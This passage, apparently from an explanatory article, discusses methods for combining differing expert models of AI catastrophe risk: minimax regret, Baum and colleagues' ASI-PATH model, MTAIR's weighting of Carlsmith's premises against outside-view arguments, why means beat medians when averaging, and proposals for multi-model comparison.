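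Another common rule is to minimise the largest *regret*, the gap between a policy's result and the best result available under the same model. The largest regret is 15 points for alignment research, 12 for limits on access and 2.7 for the pause, so this rule selects the pause, which the previous rule excluded. The rule is less neutral than it looks, because the survival model's numbers are so large that they largely determine the answer. Robust choice therefore avoids explicit weights but still requires deciding what counts as robust and which models are credible enough to include.

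Sometimes the models will rank the policies in the same order, and then the choice of weights doesn't affect which policy comes out best. Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out that two models can give very different estimates of the damage and still agree on which measures help most. They suggest that this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. The models in the table don't agree in this way, since a different policy comes out best under each one.

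### Attempts to do this for AI

Some researchers have calculated how expert disagreement affects estimates of AI risk, but mostly within a single model structure. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses a model called ASI-PATH to represent a dispute between Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. It treats their views as different values for the same three parameters, which cover whether people could evaluate an AI system's values, whether people could build a system with desirable values, and whether a system could develop such values itself. Baum and colleagues found that the disagreement could greatly change the estimated risk. It could also change the policy, because how strictly people should confine an AI system depended on the balance between the first two parameters.

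MTAIR's working model lets users enter their own probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises, see those of his reviewers, and decide how much weight each reviewer deserves. Users can also weight Carlsmith's model against "outside view" arguments, which compare AI to other cases without listing steps to catastrophe. Two such arguments are that past predictions of disaster have often been wrong and that humans have displaced less intelligent species. If Carlsmith's model gave a user 9% and the outside view gave 1%, a weighted average would be 7% with three times as much weight on Carlsmith's model, and 5% with equal weights. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which gave the outside view more influence than the default setting did.

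The builders also used the model to show why an average should use means rather than medians. When they made Carlsmith's probabilities increasingly uncertain, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean barely changed. If the model had instead listed problems, all of which people must solve to survive, the same uncertainty would have raised the median risk. The mean is stable because, for two independent quantities, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. If a government averaged medians, the choice between a chain of steps and a list of requirements would affect the answer twice, through each model's structure and through how the government summarised the uncertainty.

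The MTAIR model contains only one detailed account of how a catastrophe would happen. Its builders say that "in theory" they could add a model in which survival requires several things to go right, and they name a report they could start from. They also suggest adding a shorter version of Carlsmith's chain and models with more specific assumptions about how developers will build advanced AI. The workshop participants thought Carlsmith's structure was biased towards optimism, but they wanted to balance it against a pessimistic one instead of replacing it. The builders did not make that comparison.

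The project's earlier plans included *pile sorting*. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* describes how an expert sorts cards bearing AI safety terms into groups, adds any missing terms and explains the arrangement. Organisers could use this to check whether two experts mean the same thing by "control" before comparing or weighting their models.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues make the most explicit recent proposal. At a workshop on AI risk modelling, 22 experts moved towards a consensus that the field will need several models, partly because different decisions call for different ones. A regulator deciding whether a system has crossed a danger threshold may want a cautious upper estimate, while someone choosing between safety measures needs an accurate account of causes. Their report recommends comparing models with different structures and suggests Bayesian model averaging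 as one way to combine them. It does not specify how to do this systematically or try it on any AI risk.

When a reviewer of Carlsmith's report had a structural objection to how he divided up the problem and left a premise blank, MTAIR's tool displays "Null" instead of a risk. A user can give that reviewer any weight, but there is no estimate to multiply by it.
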